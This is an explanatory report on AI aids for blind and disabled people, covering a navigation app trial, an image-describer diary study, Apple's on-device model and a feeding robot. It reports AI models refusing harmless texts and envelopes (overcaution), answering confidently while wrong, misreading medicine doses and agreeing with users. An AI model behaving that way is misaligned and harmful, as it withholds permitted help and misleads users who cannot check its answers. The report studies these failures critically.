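The Harvard engineers recruited 14 people, nine blind and five with a visual impairment, through a centre for the blind in Massachusetts, according to Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026). Each person walked an outdoor route and an indoor obstacle course with a white cane, once using Google Maps and once using Mobilio.

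| Measure | With Mobilio, compared with Google Maps |
|---|---|
| Time on the outdoor route | about 13% shorter |
| Spoken corrections | about 72% fewer |
| Contacts on the obstacle course | about 41% fewer |
| Time on the obstacle course | about 17% longer |

Harvard's own account leaves out the last result, which matters because people who walk more slowly probably bump into fewer things, so part of the 41 percent may come from caution. The benefit also depends on whether the cane or the body touched the obstacles. Cane users find obstacles by touching them with the cane, which is far less serious than hitting them with a shin or shoulder.

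Google Maps does not detect obstacles, so the indoor test was close to a comparison between Mobilio with a cane and a cane alone. That comparison is reasonable, since many people walk with only a cane, but it doesn't show whether Mobilio is better than other navigation aids for blind people.

The test depended on someone watching each participant and correcting them aloud when they went wrong. If a walker needed ten corrections with Google Maps, a 72 percent reduction would still leave about three with Mobilio, and on an ordinary walk nobody would be there to give them. Harvard SEAS also reports that Mobilio was about as reliable as a human guide at getting people to their destination without major errors. That is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the route in advance.

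#### Rare accidents

A test this small can't show that an app is safe. Suppose one walk in five included a dangerous moment, such as a step into traffic. The chance that 14 walkers would all avoid one is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 percent. A perfect record over 14 walks would therefore rule out only dangers that occur on at least about one walk in five. To show with similar confidence that fewer than one walk in 1,000 includes a dangerous moment, testers would need about 3,000 walks without one. Even a rate that low matters, because someone who goes out and comes back every day makes about 700 walks a year.

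A short test also cannot show how people's habits change. After months of good guidance, a user might sweep the cane less carefully. The cane is the main protection against Mobilio's mistakes, so this would make each mistake more dangerous. If the network labelled a road as pavement, the user would normally feel the kerb with the cane, but a lowered kerb gives much less warning.

Liu and Slade acknowledge that Mobilio needs further tests in more places, in different weather and over longer periods. Snow, for example, could hide the edge of a pavement. A trial of VIS4ION, a wearable navigation aid that works with a smartphone, has a more suitable design. According to the trial record on Syfrah, one group will use the device for six months and then go without it for six, while another does the reverse. The trial can therefore compare each person's results with and without the device, and it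 lasts long enough for habits to form.

#### The wider record

Trials of navigation aids are usually small. In a study of 20 people with blindness or low vision, participants took fewer wrong turns and touched fewer things with the cane when using UNav, another phone app, than when following spoken directions given in person, according to NYU Langone Health, which helped to develop the app. *Audio-motor and related audio-spatial interventions for spatial function* (2026), a systematic review of aids and training that use sound, found only ten suitable studies, with 151 participants in all. Some people improved at specific tasks, such as locating a sound, but the review rates the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

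Few prototypes become products. Zandi and colleagues cite an earlier review of 75 systems, none of which had reached the last stages of development, in which a technology is shown to work in real use. Only 39 percent of the projects involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design. Mobilio's developers did consult them, but Harvard describes Mobilio as an app that people could one day download.

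In a forum discussion of a different app, *EyeGuide Vision* (2026), a cane user who has been blind from birth argued that no technology can replace a traveller's own skills and that walking with a phone in the hand is often unsafe. Mobilio's chest straps remove the need to hold the phone, but the point about skills is a good reason to treat Mobilio as an addition to mobility training.

### An image describer in daily use

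Unlike a walking guide, an image describer requires the user to stop, point the camera and make a request, as *InSight* (2026) points out, so it is poorly suited to someone on the move. But it can describe a sculpture, a menu or a tax form without anyone having built a system for that purpose. It uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text.

The best evidence on how well this works at home comes from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Researchers don't have access to usage data from commercial apps, so the team built an imitation called VisionPal, which ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Thirteen blind people and seven with low vision used it for two weeks in late 2024 and produced 551 diary entries, each containing a photo, the app's description and any conversation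 that followed. All 20 had used such apps before, so the results may not apply to beginners.

Participants used the image describer for many things that a narrow app would not have covered. A Paralympic athlete checked that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. A man moving house used it to find the right boxes. A potter asked how his clay sculptures would look to a sighted person.

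The first description of each photo was usually right. The researchers gave 3 points to a description with no false details, 2 to one with a single false detail and 1 to anything worse. The average was 2.9, and 92 percent of descriptions scored 3. In the team's earlier study of an app with an older kind of model, the average was only 1.96. However, the researchers had told GPT-4o to keep each description to one sentence, which gave it fewer details to get wrong. Omissions also didn't lower the score, so a vague description could get full marks.

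#### Follow-up questions

The app did much worse when people asked for details. They asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, and 156 of these were about text or graphics.

| Result | All questions | Text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partly correct, with nothing false | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
| Contained false information | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| App declined to answer | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
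| App ignored the question or failed | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |

These percentages include questions the app didn't answer. When it did try to answer, 26 percent of its replies contained something false. For text and graphics, such as a label or a letter, the figure was 46 percent.

The errors were often in numbers, such as cooking times, temperatures and medicine doses. The app did better on other kinds of question, and answered 77 percent of those about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, fully correctly. A slightly inaccurate description of a shirt can still be useful in a way that a dose with one wrong digit cannot.

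Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers tune language models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer a plausible answer to an admission of uncertainty, so a model may learn to guess. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits one of the findings. The app tended to answer confidently even when the text was unreadable, and when it did decline to read something, it was mostly because it had classed the content as sensitive.

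The refusals were also inconsistent. The app refused to read the details on an envelope for one participant but read out a whole letter with salary information for another. Such refusals can hurt users, because the alternative may be to show a private letter to a neighbour.

### The wrong dose

The researchers describe errors in which the app gave the wrong strength for a medicine, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. If a woman needs 200 mg and the app tells her that her 200 mg tablets contain 100 mg each, she may take two and get twice her dose.

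If glare hides part of the label, the model may score "100" and "200" almost equally as the next token, but the user hears only the one the software picked. Both are ordinary strengths for a tablet, so the wrong one sounds as plausible as the right one. A blind user who has doubts can't check by looking at the label again, and the bottle and the tablets may feel the same at either strength.

Some errors are so absurd that users notice them, which makes them much less dangerous than small errors. A participant in research by the American Foundation for the Blind asked an AI tool how to use a medicine, and it told them to chew four tablets twice a day. The medicine was a tube of ointment or something similar, so the participant knew at once that the answer was wrong. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes this account, which presumably comes from the foundation's report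 *The AI Quagmire* (2026).

Asking the app again is a weak check. VisionPal sent the photo and the whole conversation back to the model with every new question, so the model's input included its earlier answer. The model may repeat that answer or, because language models tend to agree with users, accept whatever the user suggests. Taking a new photo from another angle is a better check, because glare or a curve in the label may no longer hide the same digit, and asking a pharmacist or a sighted friend is better still.

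The researchers had sensibly told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, but people still asked it to identify medicines and confirm doses. They will have the same need when they use a commercial app.

Text readers with a narrower task than GPT-4o are not necessarily better at this job. In a test that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite, two older tools, Seeing AI and OrCam, read every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13 percent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Their failures may have been easier to notice, though, because a label with most of its words missing sounds more obviously wrong than a fluent sentence with one wrong digit.

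#### Trust without a way to check

Participants gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 "trustworthy". They gave one of the two lowest ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries with a completed survey. These ratings can't be matched directly with the 122 false answers, because some entries contained several questions and others had no survey. But participants evidently missed many of the errors or did not mind them.

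Most low ratings followed errors that the user had discovered. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see it. If he had been alone, he might well have eaten the cheese and given the app a high rating. Another participant discovered that the app had given him the wrong aeroplane seat number only after it caused confusion during boarding.

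So a trust rating partly measures how often people notice the app's mistakes, and they notice fewer when they have no independent way to check. One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers because they had so often seemed right. That was reasonable for the one-sentence descriptions, which were reliable, but the app gives its much less reliable answers about text in the same voice and tone.

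People with some sight probably have an advantage here, because they may be able to compare an app's answer with what they see. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of a navigation app for people with low vision, points out that they rely heavily on their remaining vision in daily life. Blind people can also check answers, for example by touch, smell or asking others, but *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that many errors remain hard to detect without sight. It also cites an experiment in which blind people explored an image by touch, part by part, instead of listening to one caption. They became more sceptical of the AI's mistakes, probably because a false caption is harder to believe when its parts don't fit together.

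### Long answers to short questions

An accurate answer can still be unhelpful if it is too long. Someone listening to a paragraph can't skim it for the one word that matters, as a sighted reader can. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific detail they need.

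The study is probably *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mostly at Maryland. The team taught 11 blind people several ways to phrase requests to control the answers, then had them use Be My AI for ten days. Participants took three turns on average, and sometimes as many as 21, to get what they wanted. The replies were typically about ten times as long as their questions.

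In one laboratory exercise, a participant told the system how much detail to give and asked it to focus on where a box of snacks was. A general-purpose model can follow instructions like these, whereas Mobilio can adjust its beeps but can't take a request for something new. But the user then has to do work that a better assistant would do itself. In the diary study, a participant who found that VisionPal's answers had too little detail compared getting all the information to "pulling teeth". A fixed length can't suit both participants, and a good assistant would first find out what the user is trying to do.

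### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the diary study's error rates may overstate the problem today. The most useful comparison with later models is a test by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABench*. The team, mostly at Nanjing University, collected 47 hours of video, nearly all of it filmed by visually impaired people. It tested models on three tasks:

- warning the user of something ahead, such as steps or an obstacle, without being asked
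- answering a question about the scene
- guiding the user through a physical task, such as finding an object, one step at a time

| Model | Warnings | Questions | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 17.7 | 31.1 | 22.6 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 9.2 | 25.0 | 16.4 |

Higher scores are better. The GPT-4o in this table appears to be the same version that VisionPal used. GPT-5, which came out a year later, scored about 6 points higher on questions and less than 3 points higher on warnings. These gains are too small to suggest that the errors in the diary study had gone away. GPT-5 also graded the answers on questions and guidance, including its own, which may have inflated its scores. All of these models are more than a year old, and today's best models may do considerably better.

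The warnings are hard because the model has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. Most language models only respond to a request. To test the open-weight models, the team gave each one a fixed question, whether the user should be warned, with the options A for yes and B for no. After every frame of video, software read the model's scores for the two options, a and b, and converted them into a probability:

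probability of a warning = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 percent. This in effect turns a general-purpose model into a detector, with the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a fall detector.

GPT-5 scored 18.9 on obstacles and 8.7 on pedestrian traffic lights. These scores combine the timing of a warning with its content, so they are not the share of hazards that the model detected. Even so, they are too low for anyone to rely on such a model to cross a road. Some mistakes came from blurred or tilted video. In others, the model's response did not seem to account for the user's blindness. For example, when asked to help find an object, a model might tell the user to pick it up without describing where it was.

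In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), eight blind or low-vision people tried ChatGPT's live video feature in nine real situations. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, exploratory work by Chang's group found that such systems handled simple questions about a still scene well but failed when people wanted spatial guidance in a changing one. Google now has a competing feature for blind and low-vision users, Guided Vision in Gemini Live, which describes the view from an Android phone's camera. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) explains how to use it.

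### On the phone or in the cloud

VIABench also includes results for both models that could run on a phone and models that need a server. InternVL3.5-4B has about 4 billion parameters, close to the most that a flagship phone can run. It scored about half as high as GPT-5 on questions and less than half as high on guidance. Both models scored poorly on warnings, InternVL3.5-4B with 17.7 and GPT-5 with 21.9. That gap is much smaller, but it is uncertain because the team tested the two models by different methods.

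Moving the general-purpose model onto the phone would therefore make its descriptions much less accurate, at least with models of that generation. But it would keep a blind user's photos private, which matters more here than for most apps. Of the 551 diary entries, 91 contained sensitive material, such as medical details, financial papers or faces. An app that uses a cloud model sends all of these photos to a company's server, and the user may not know that a bank statement is visible at the edge of a picture.

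Running on the phone would also remove the need for a connection. In the diary study, 18 questions got no answer because the request to the server failed or timed out. Such failures and delays matter more to someone walking than to someone reading a recipe, who can ask again. A person walking at 1.3 metres a second covers nearly 4 metres during a three-second delay, so there is good reason to run a walking guide on the phone.

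Mobilio provides both benefits without a large model because it only has to find a path and avoid obstacles. Nobody appears to have tested it on VIABench, and its own trial did not include a general-purpose model, so there is no direct evidence that it detects hazards better than GPT-5. But people have completed a walking route with it. A user could sensibly have both apps, using Mobilio to walk to a restaurant and an image describer to read the menu.

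### Warnings and admissions of doubt

The major commercial products lack two features that would make mistakes less dangerous, according to a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*. They do not put safety first by interrupting to warn of hazards, and they do not indicate how reliable each answer is (*Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues*, 2026, a news report on the review).

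A hazard interrupt would stop whatever the app was saying and warn the user of danger. For example, an app describing a shop window should break off if the user is walking towards an open cellar door. This needs a detector that runs constantly and responds quickly, which is closer to Mobilio's design than to an image describer's. Like a fall detector, it would also need a low false-alarm rate.

A reliability cue would tell the user how far to trust each answer. One participant in the diary study wanted the app to indicate when it wasn't sure. The cue would be most useful for text, where the app's errors were most common and hardest to notice. But it helps only if the model is well calibrated, and poor calibration is also a problem for language models on phones. If an app reported 95 percent certainty for every medication dose it read, including those it misread, people would trust its mistakes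 even more.

For medicines, scanning the barcode may be safer than relying on a better cue. The last digit of a standard product barcode is calculated from the others, so the software can detect a single misread digit and reject the scan. The user hears when a scan has failed. After a successful scan, the app can look up the product and its strength in a database instead of reading them from a photo. The user still has to find the barcode on the packet, and it won't contain any instructions the pharmacist has added for that patient.

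## A general language model on the phone: Apple's on-device model

Recent iPhones, iPads and Macs contain a general-purpose language model with about 3 billion parameters. It can summarise notifications, rewrite messages and answer requests from other companies' apps without contacting a server. Despite its small size, it can write almost any text in reply to almost any request. An audit in August 2026 found that its summaries were mostly faithful to their sources, but that most of its answers to factual questions were wrong, although it rated its confidence in them at about 99 percent.

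### What Apple ships

Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes the 2025 version of the model. Most of the model's weights are stored at 2 bits each, so 3 billion of them take about 0.75 GB. Rounding weights this coarsely usually makes a model much worse. To limit the damage, Apple simulated the rounding during training so that the weights could adjust to it, then trained a small set of extra weights to recover some of the lost quality. Apple reports that the compressed model did about 4.6 percent worse on a maths test and 1.5 percent better on a test of general knowledge.

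In 2026 Apple replaced this model with two new ones. AFM 3 Core still has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for Apple's most capable devices, has 20 billion, which would take up 5 GB even at 2 bits each. Apple therefore keeps the full model in the device's flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters into working memory at a time. Flash is too slow to fetch different weights for every token, so the model selects a set of weights after processing the request and changes it only occasionally. *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) lists the features that the new generation supports.

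Apple built both models with Google. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, both are distilled from Google's Gemini models, so even the small model on the phone depends on a frontier lab's large models. Apple also runs three larger models on servers for harder requests.

Apple's human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's reply on 45.6 percent of text prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3 percent. That is a clear improvement, but a preference score doesn't measure how often either model is wrong.

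### How apps call the model

Since 2025, developers have been able to use the 3-billion-parameter model in their own apps at no charge. A recipe app, for example, could use it to turn a pasted recipe into a shopping list:

1. The developer writes an instruction and defines the form of the answer, such as a list of items that each have a name and a quantity.
2. Apple's software adds this definition to the prompt and runs the model.
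3. Before the software picks each token, it rules out any that would break the required form. Where a number belongs, for instance, the model can't write a word.
4. The app receives the finished list as data it can use directly.

This guarantees the form of the answer but not its accuracy, so the quantity of flour will be a number but may be wrong.

The model can also call tools, which are functions that the app runs, such as a calendar search. Apple's software prevents it from calling a tool that doesn't exist.

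Apple's own features use specialised versions of the model. For each task, Apple trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. An adapter is small because it represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin ones. A table with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns holds 4 million weights. An adapter of rank 32, the size that Apple's developer kit produces, needs one table of 2,000 by 32 and another of 32 by 2,000. Together these hold 128,000 weights, or 3.2 percent as many as the full table.

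Other developers get the base model without Apple's adapters. They can train their own adapters, which Apple suggests only for advanced uses, but they have to retrain them whenever Apple updates the base model. Apple warns that the base model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" and recommends it for jobs such as summarising a text or extracting names from it, where the facts are in the input. But the model's design doesn't stop an app from using it to answer questions about history or medicine.

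### The false headlines

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts into a line or two. On 21 November 2024 one of them reduced three New York Times alerts to a list that began "Netanyahu arrested", although the article was about the International Criminal Court issuing a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In December another summary, shown under the name of BBC News, included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. The other two items in the summary were accurate, which probably made the false one more believable.

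Apple did not respond until January 2025, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. By then there had been more errors. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that one alert named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before the match had been played, and another falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

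Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Neither a language model nor a human editor can meet that standard. The BBC objected more specifically that errors it had not written appeared under its name.

Nobody outside Apple knows how common the errors were, since you can't estimate a rate from a few widely shared screenshots. But even a low rate matters when so many people use the feature. If a million phones each showed ten news summaries a day and one summary in 10,000 was false, people would receive 1,000 false summaries a day.

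Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood that the notification summaries came from Apple's 3-billion-parameter on-device model. If so, they came from a version that Apple had specialised for the task. The output is still free text, so specialising the model did not make it a narrow system in the way that a fall detector is.

#### What followed

News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users now choose whether to turn them on, and the summaries appear in italics, labeled as written by Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). AppleInsider quotes the red warning that comes with the option: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The feature reached the public with iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought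 back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

The label largely resolves the BBC's complaint about authorship. It helps less with accuracy, because true and false summaries appear in the same italics. The advice to verify summaries is also hard to act on, since summaries are meant to save people from opening every alert.

*On-Device Foundational Biases*, published by the non-profit group AI Forensics in February 2026, reports a different kind of fault. It is based partly on the model's summaries of 200 invented news stories, which mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53 percent of cases when the character was white, 64 percent when Black, and over 80 percent when Hispanic or Asian. A check for false statements would miss this difference, because each mention is true to the story.

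AI Forensics also had the model summarize 900 ambiguous social situations. In 15 percent of the summaries, the model made an association that was not in the text, and 72 percent of these associations, or about 97, followed a stereotype. However, AI Forensics used the model through Apple's developer interface, according to The Decoder, so Apple's own notification summaries may show more or less of this bias.

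### The August 2026 audit

The most thorough independent test of the model's reliability is *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026). The researchers tested the base model on a laptop, through the interface developers use, and compared it with three open-weight models of similar size: Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral's Ministral 3B. They counted an answer as confident if the model rated its confidence at 80 or higher out of 100.

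| Result | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises answered confidently | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Factual questions answered confidently but wrongly | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Harmless texts it refused to summarise | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries supported by the source text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

#### False premises

A false-premise question, such as "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature?", assumes something untrue. She won prizes in physics and chemistry, so a good reply would correct the mistake or decline to answer. Apple's model did so for 34 of 110 such questions and confidently answered the other 76.

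The model refused only 1 of the 150 ordinary questions that Pandey and colleagues included as controls, so it was sometimes reacting to a false premise rather than refusing at random. But it did so much less often than the other three models.

#### Factual questions

On about 2,900 factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8 percent. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 70.1 points. Because nearly every answer had almost the same confidence, the accuracy follows from a subtraction:

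share of right answers ≈ 98.8 − 70.1 = 28.7 percent

The stated confidence was also useless for ranking answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only 47 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50 percent.

Some of these results are typical of small models. Gemma was confidently wrong nearly as often, and its confidence was no more informative. Apple also says it did not build the model for the kind of general knowledge that trivia tests. The results on false premises and refusals are more specific to Apple's model.

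#### Summaries

Apple does recommend the model for summarisation, and here it had the best score of the four for faithfulness to the source. But it refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless emails, news items and technical texts. The more permissive setting Apple offers developers for this kind of work changed the outcome for only 1 of 304 texts.

The faithfulness score appears to cover only the 253 texts that Apple's model summarised. If so, the model produced about 218 faithful summaries from 310 texts, compared with about 252 for Gemma, 230 for Llama and 211 for Ministral. A developer who needs a summary of every text might do better with Gemma, even though the summaries Apple's model does produce are more often faithful.

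### Why wrong answers look like right ones

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader can tell it is doubtful. To test whether this is possible, Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident short answers from Apple's model, 858 right and 2,161 wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. They trained two classifiers to separate right from wrong answers using only these features. The classifiers scored 0.55 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

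The likely reason is that the form of an answer depends mostly on the question. The model answers a question that begins "In which year" with a year, whether or not it learned the right one well in training. "1911" and "1912" have the same length and readability, and neither contains hedging words. The stated confidence doesn't help because the model generates "99" the same way it generates the year, and Apple's interface doesn't give developers the underlying probabilities.

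The detection scores were 0.54 for Gemma, 0.59 for Llama and 0.64 for Ministral, so no model's errors were easy to spot. Gemma's score also means the paper is not quite right when it claims that the errors of Apple's model were the hardest to detect of any model tested.

The test did not take the meaning of the answers into account. A reader who knows the subject can still recognise a mistake, but people mostly ask about things they don't know. A sensible user could also distrust all of the model's factual answers, because 72 percent of the confident ones in this test were wrong. Hidden errors may be more dangerous in a better model, because users have good reason to trust most of what it writes. The same problem arises when an image describer misreads a digit on a medicine label.

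### Asking the same question five times

Pandey and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. The app asks the same question several times in separate sessions and compares the answers, which can vary because the software picks each token partly at random. If one answer is far more probable than the rest, most of the samples will agree, but if several are about equally probable, the samples will tend to scatter.

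agreement = number of samples with the most common answer ÷ number of samples

Suppose an app samples the model five times and shows an answer only if at least four samples agree. The answers below are invented for illustration.

| Question | Five samples | Agreement | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa, Ottawa, Ottawa, Ottawa, Ottawa | 100% | Ottawa |
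| When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature? | 1911, 1903, 1911, 1921, 1908 | 40% | No answer |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney, Sydney, Canberra, Sydney, Sydney | 80% | Sydney |

The last answer is wrong, since the capital is Canberra. Agreement measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong.

If a model gives a particular answer with probability p each time, the chance that at least four of five samples contain it is

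p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

This is 92 percent when p is 0.9 and 9 percent when p is 0.4. So the check blocks most shaky answers and lets most firm ones through, whether they are right or wrong.

It worked much better than any signal from a single answer. On the same scale as before, the scores for separating right answers from wrong ones were:

| Signal | Trivia | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
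| Hedging in the model's reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the reply | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Pandey and colleagues set the threshold on some of the questions and tested the check on others. On 76 false-premise questions, the check cut confident false answers from 57 (75.0 percent) to 2 (2.6 percent). This result overstates the method's value, however, because software that never answered anything would have scored even better.

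The test on 103 factual questions is more informative. Confident wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, but right answers also fell, from 44 to 24. The app would have answered only 29 questions, or 28 percent, and 83 percent of those answers were right. That may be a good trade for medical questions, but users of a quiz app would probably give up if it left nearly three-quarters of their questions unanswered.

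#### Time and battery

Generating five samples takes about five times as much text generation as generating one. Shekar and colleagues' tests of a smaller model on an Android phone give an idea of the delay. The model generated 26.0 tokens per second at first and 15.4 when they repeated the same test after the phone had warmed up. At those speeds, a 40-token answer takes 1.5 to 2.6 seconds, and five in a row take 8 to 13 seconds.

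An app can shorten the wait by generating the five answers at the same time, because the processor can then use each weight it fetches from memory for all five. This also saves some energy, but the check will still use more battery than a single answer. Developers could reserve the check for questions where a mistake would be serious.

The check is also harder to apply to summaries. Software can compare the names of two capital cities directly, but five accurate summaries of an article may all use different words. It would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, probably with another language model. The audit tested sampling only on short final answers, so it doesn't show whether sampling would have stopped the false headlines.

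### How far to trust the audit

Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of Apple's software they tested, but they probably tested the 2025 model, because its successors didn't reach the public until the fall of 2026. AFM 3 Core may do better, but Apple's preference scores don't measure how a model handles false premises or whether it refuses requests by mistake. The audit also did not cover the adapter-equipped versions that run Apple's own features.

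Software did all the grading. It marked a factual answer as right only if it matched a stored answer after minor tidying, so it may have rejected some right answers that were worded unexpectedly. It recognised refusals and corrections from a list of phrases, so it may have missed some of those too. GPT-4o mini judged whether the source supported each summary. A second AI model agreed with it 88 percent of the time, but no person checked either model's judgments.

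The comparison with the other three models is less certain than the results for Apple's model alone, because the other models ran on servers and Apple's ran on a laptop. This difference probably matters little. When Shekar and colleagues ran one compressed model on both a phone and a server, the pass-or-fail results matched on 171 of 180 test items.

The answer format may matter more. Pandey and colleagues mostly had Apple's model fill in a fixed format, which may have left it less room to object to a false premise. When they reran the other models with more random token sampling, the main error rates moved by at most 3.5 points, but this did not test the effect of the format. Still, the format would have to account for a gap of more than 40 points between Apple's model and Gemma on false premises.

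The audit did not involve any users. It shows that wrong answers have no visible warning sign, but not how often people believe or act on them.

### Malformed output and tool calls

Small models also make formatting errors, which matter when a program has to read the output. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters could write tool calls in JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs. Each of the 100 prompts named the tool and supplied every value, so the models only had to copy them into the right format. Each model answered every prompt twice, once always choosing the most probable token and once choosing tokens partly at random.

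Only 5 of the 1,000 replies were valid JSON as written. Many of the others contained a usable call surrounded by extra text. After software removed this text, the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 79 percent of its calls right when it chose tokens partly at random. Three of the five models never got above 7 percent.

A model can also fail completely at one type of task without its average score showing it. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 75 percent overall when it always took the most probable token. It got every calculation, email and to-do item right but failed all 20 weather requests because of their formatting.

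Random sampling reduced the score of a smaller model in the same family from 72 to 32 percent. This is a risk for the five-sample check, which depends on randomness, since some samples may disagree only because their format is broken.

These models are several years old, and Shahriar and Mastoi ran them on an ordinary computer processor without Apple's kind of control over the output. Their results are a reason to use such controls, but they don't show how well Apple's model would do. Oliveira had similar trouble with newer models in his word game. The models wrapped their JSON in extra formatting or translated its field names, and their output got worse after about three puzzles in one session. He had the app start new sessions regularly and, when a reply broke a rule, tell the model what was wrong and ask again.

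A tool call can be valid JSON and still send an email to the wrong person. Shahriar and Mastoi recommend giving the model as few permissions as possible and passing important actions on for further review. For an email, the app could show the recipient's name and wait for the user to press send.

### Safety checks on the phone

Some safety checks protect the device itself. In an early experiment, Shekar and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a Samsung phone with 8 GB of memory. The phone never recovered, and they found damage to its processor and motherboard. Their software now applies fixed rules about memory, storage and compatibility before any AI system may recommend a model, and the phone checks its free memory again before loading one. In tests, all 17 models that met these rules loaded successfully.

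Other checks deal with what the model writes. Compression can weaken a model's trained refusals, and a model that runs only on a phone has no server to check its output. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) point out in *SAFESHIELD* that app developers then bear more of the responsibility.

Their system adds four steps around a small model, which decide whether to accept a request, choose how to handle it, look for documents that could support an answer, and check the answer before the user sees it. The steps work much better when they share information. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the supporting documents from the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent.

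Apple gives developers a built-in filter for harmful requests and replies, so they don't have to build one from scratch. But such a filter can also block harmless requests, which may be why Apple's model refused 57 ordinary texts in the audit.

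## Robots that help disabled people eat and handle objects

A mistake by the model in a feeding robot may move a fork towards the user's eye, which is more dangerous than the false sentence a language model on a phone might produce. Engineers therefore add limits that work whatever the model does, such as a maximum force and an emergency stop button. If these limits prevent serious harm, an unreliable model may be acceptable, because its mistakes would lead only to delays and dropped food.

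In 2010, 1.8 million Americans needed help to eat because of a disability, according to *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at the University of Washington, developed a robot arm that feeds people with a fork. Two commercial feeding robots, Obi and the Neater Eater, cost about $8,600 and $6,500, but neither can detect food or a face. The Washington arm detects both and costs about $50,000. Its models run on a laptop that travels with it, without a cloud server.

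Two people with quadriplegia, paralysis of all four limbs, helped design the arm. For a long time, one of them, Tyler Schrenk, had let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". Schrenk died in 2023, before a planned trial in his home.

### How the arm delivers a bite

Someone first cuts the food into bite-sized pieces. The arm has a camera on its wrist and a force sensor on its fork, and the user controls it from a web page on a phone, tablet or laptop.

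| Step | Learned part | Fixed limit | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the food | A model outlines pieces of food | The arm waits | Choose an outline or tap again |
| Pick it up | A model chooses one of seven fork movements | About 50 newtons | Pause, go back or steer by hand |
| Carry it | A classifier checks for food on the fork | 4 newtons, no large swings | Pause or send the arm back |
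| Detect the mouth | A face detector | The arm waits away from the face | Cancel, or steer by hand instead |
| Bring it to the mouth | None | 1 newton, 12 cm per second | Pause or send the arm back |
| Withdraw | The food classifier, if the user turns this on | 4 newtons, 12 cm per second | Decide when it leaves, or pause it |

A newton is about the weight of a small apple, so the limit near the face allows only a light push. Piercing a piece of chicken takes much more force.

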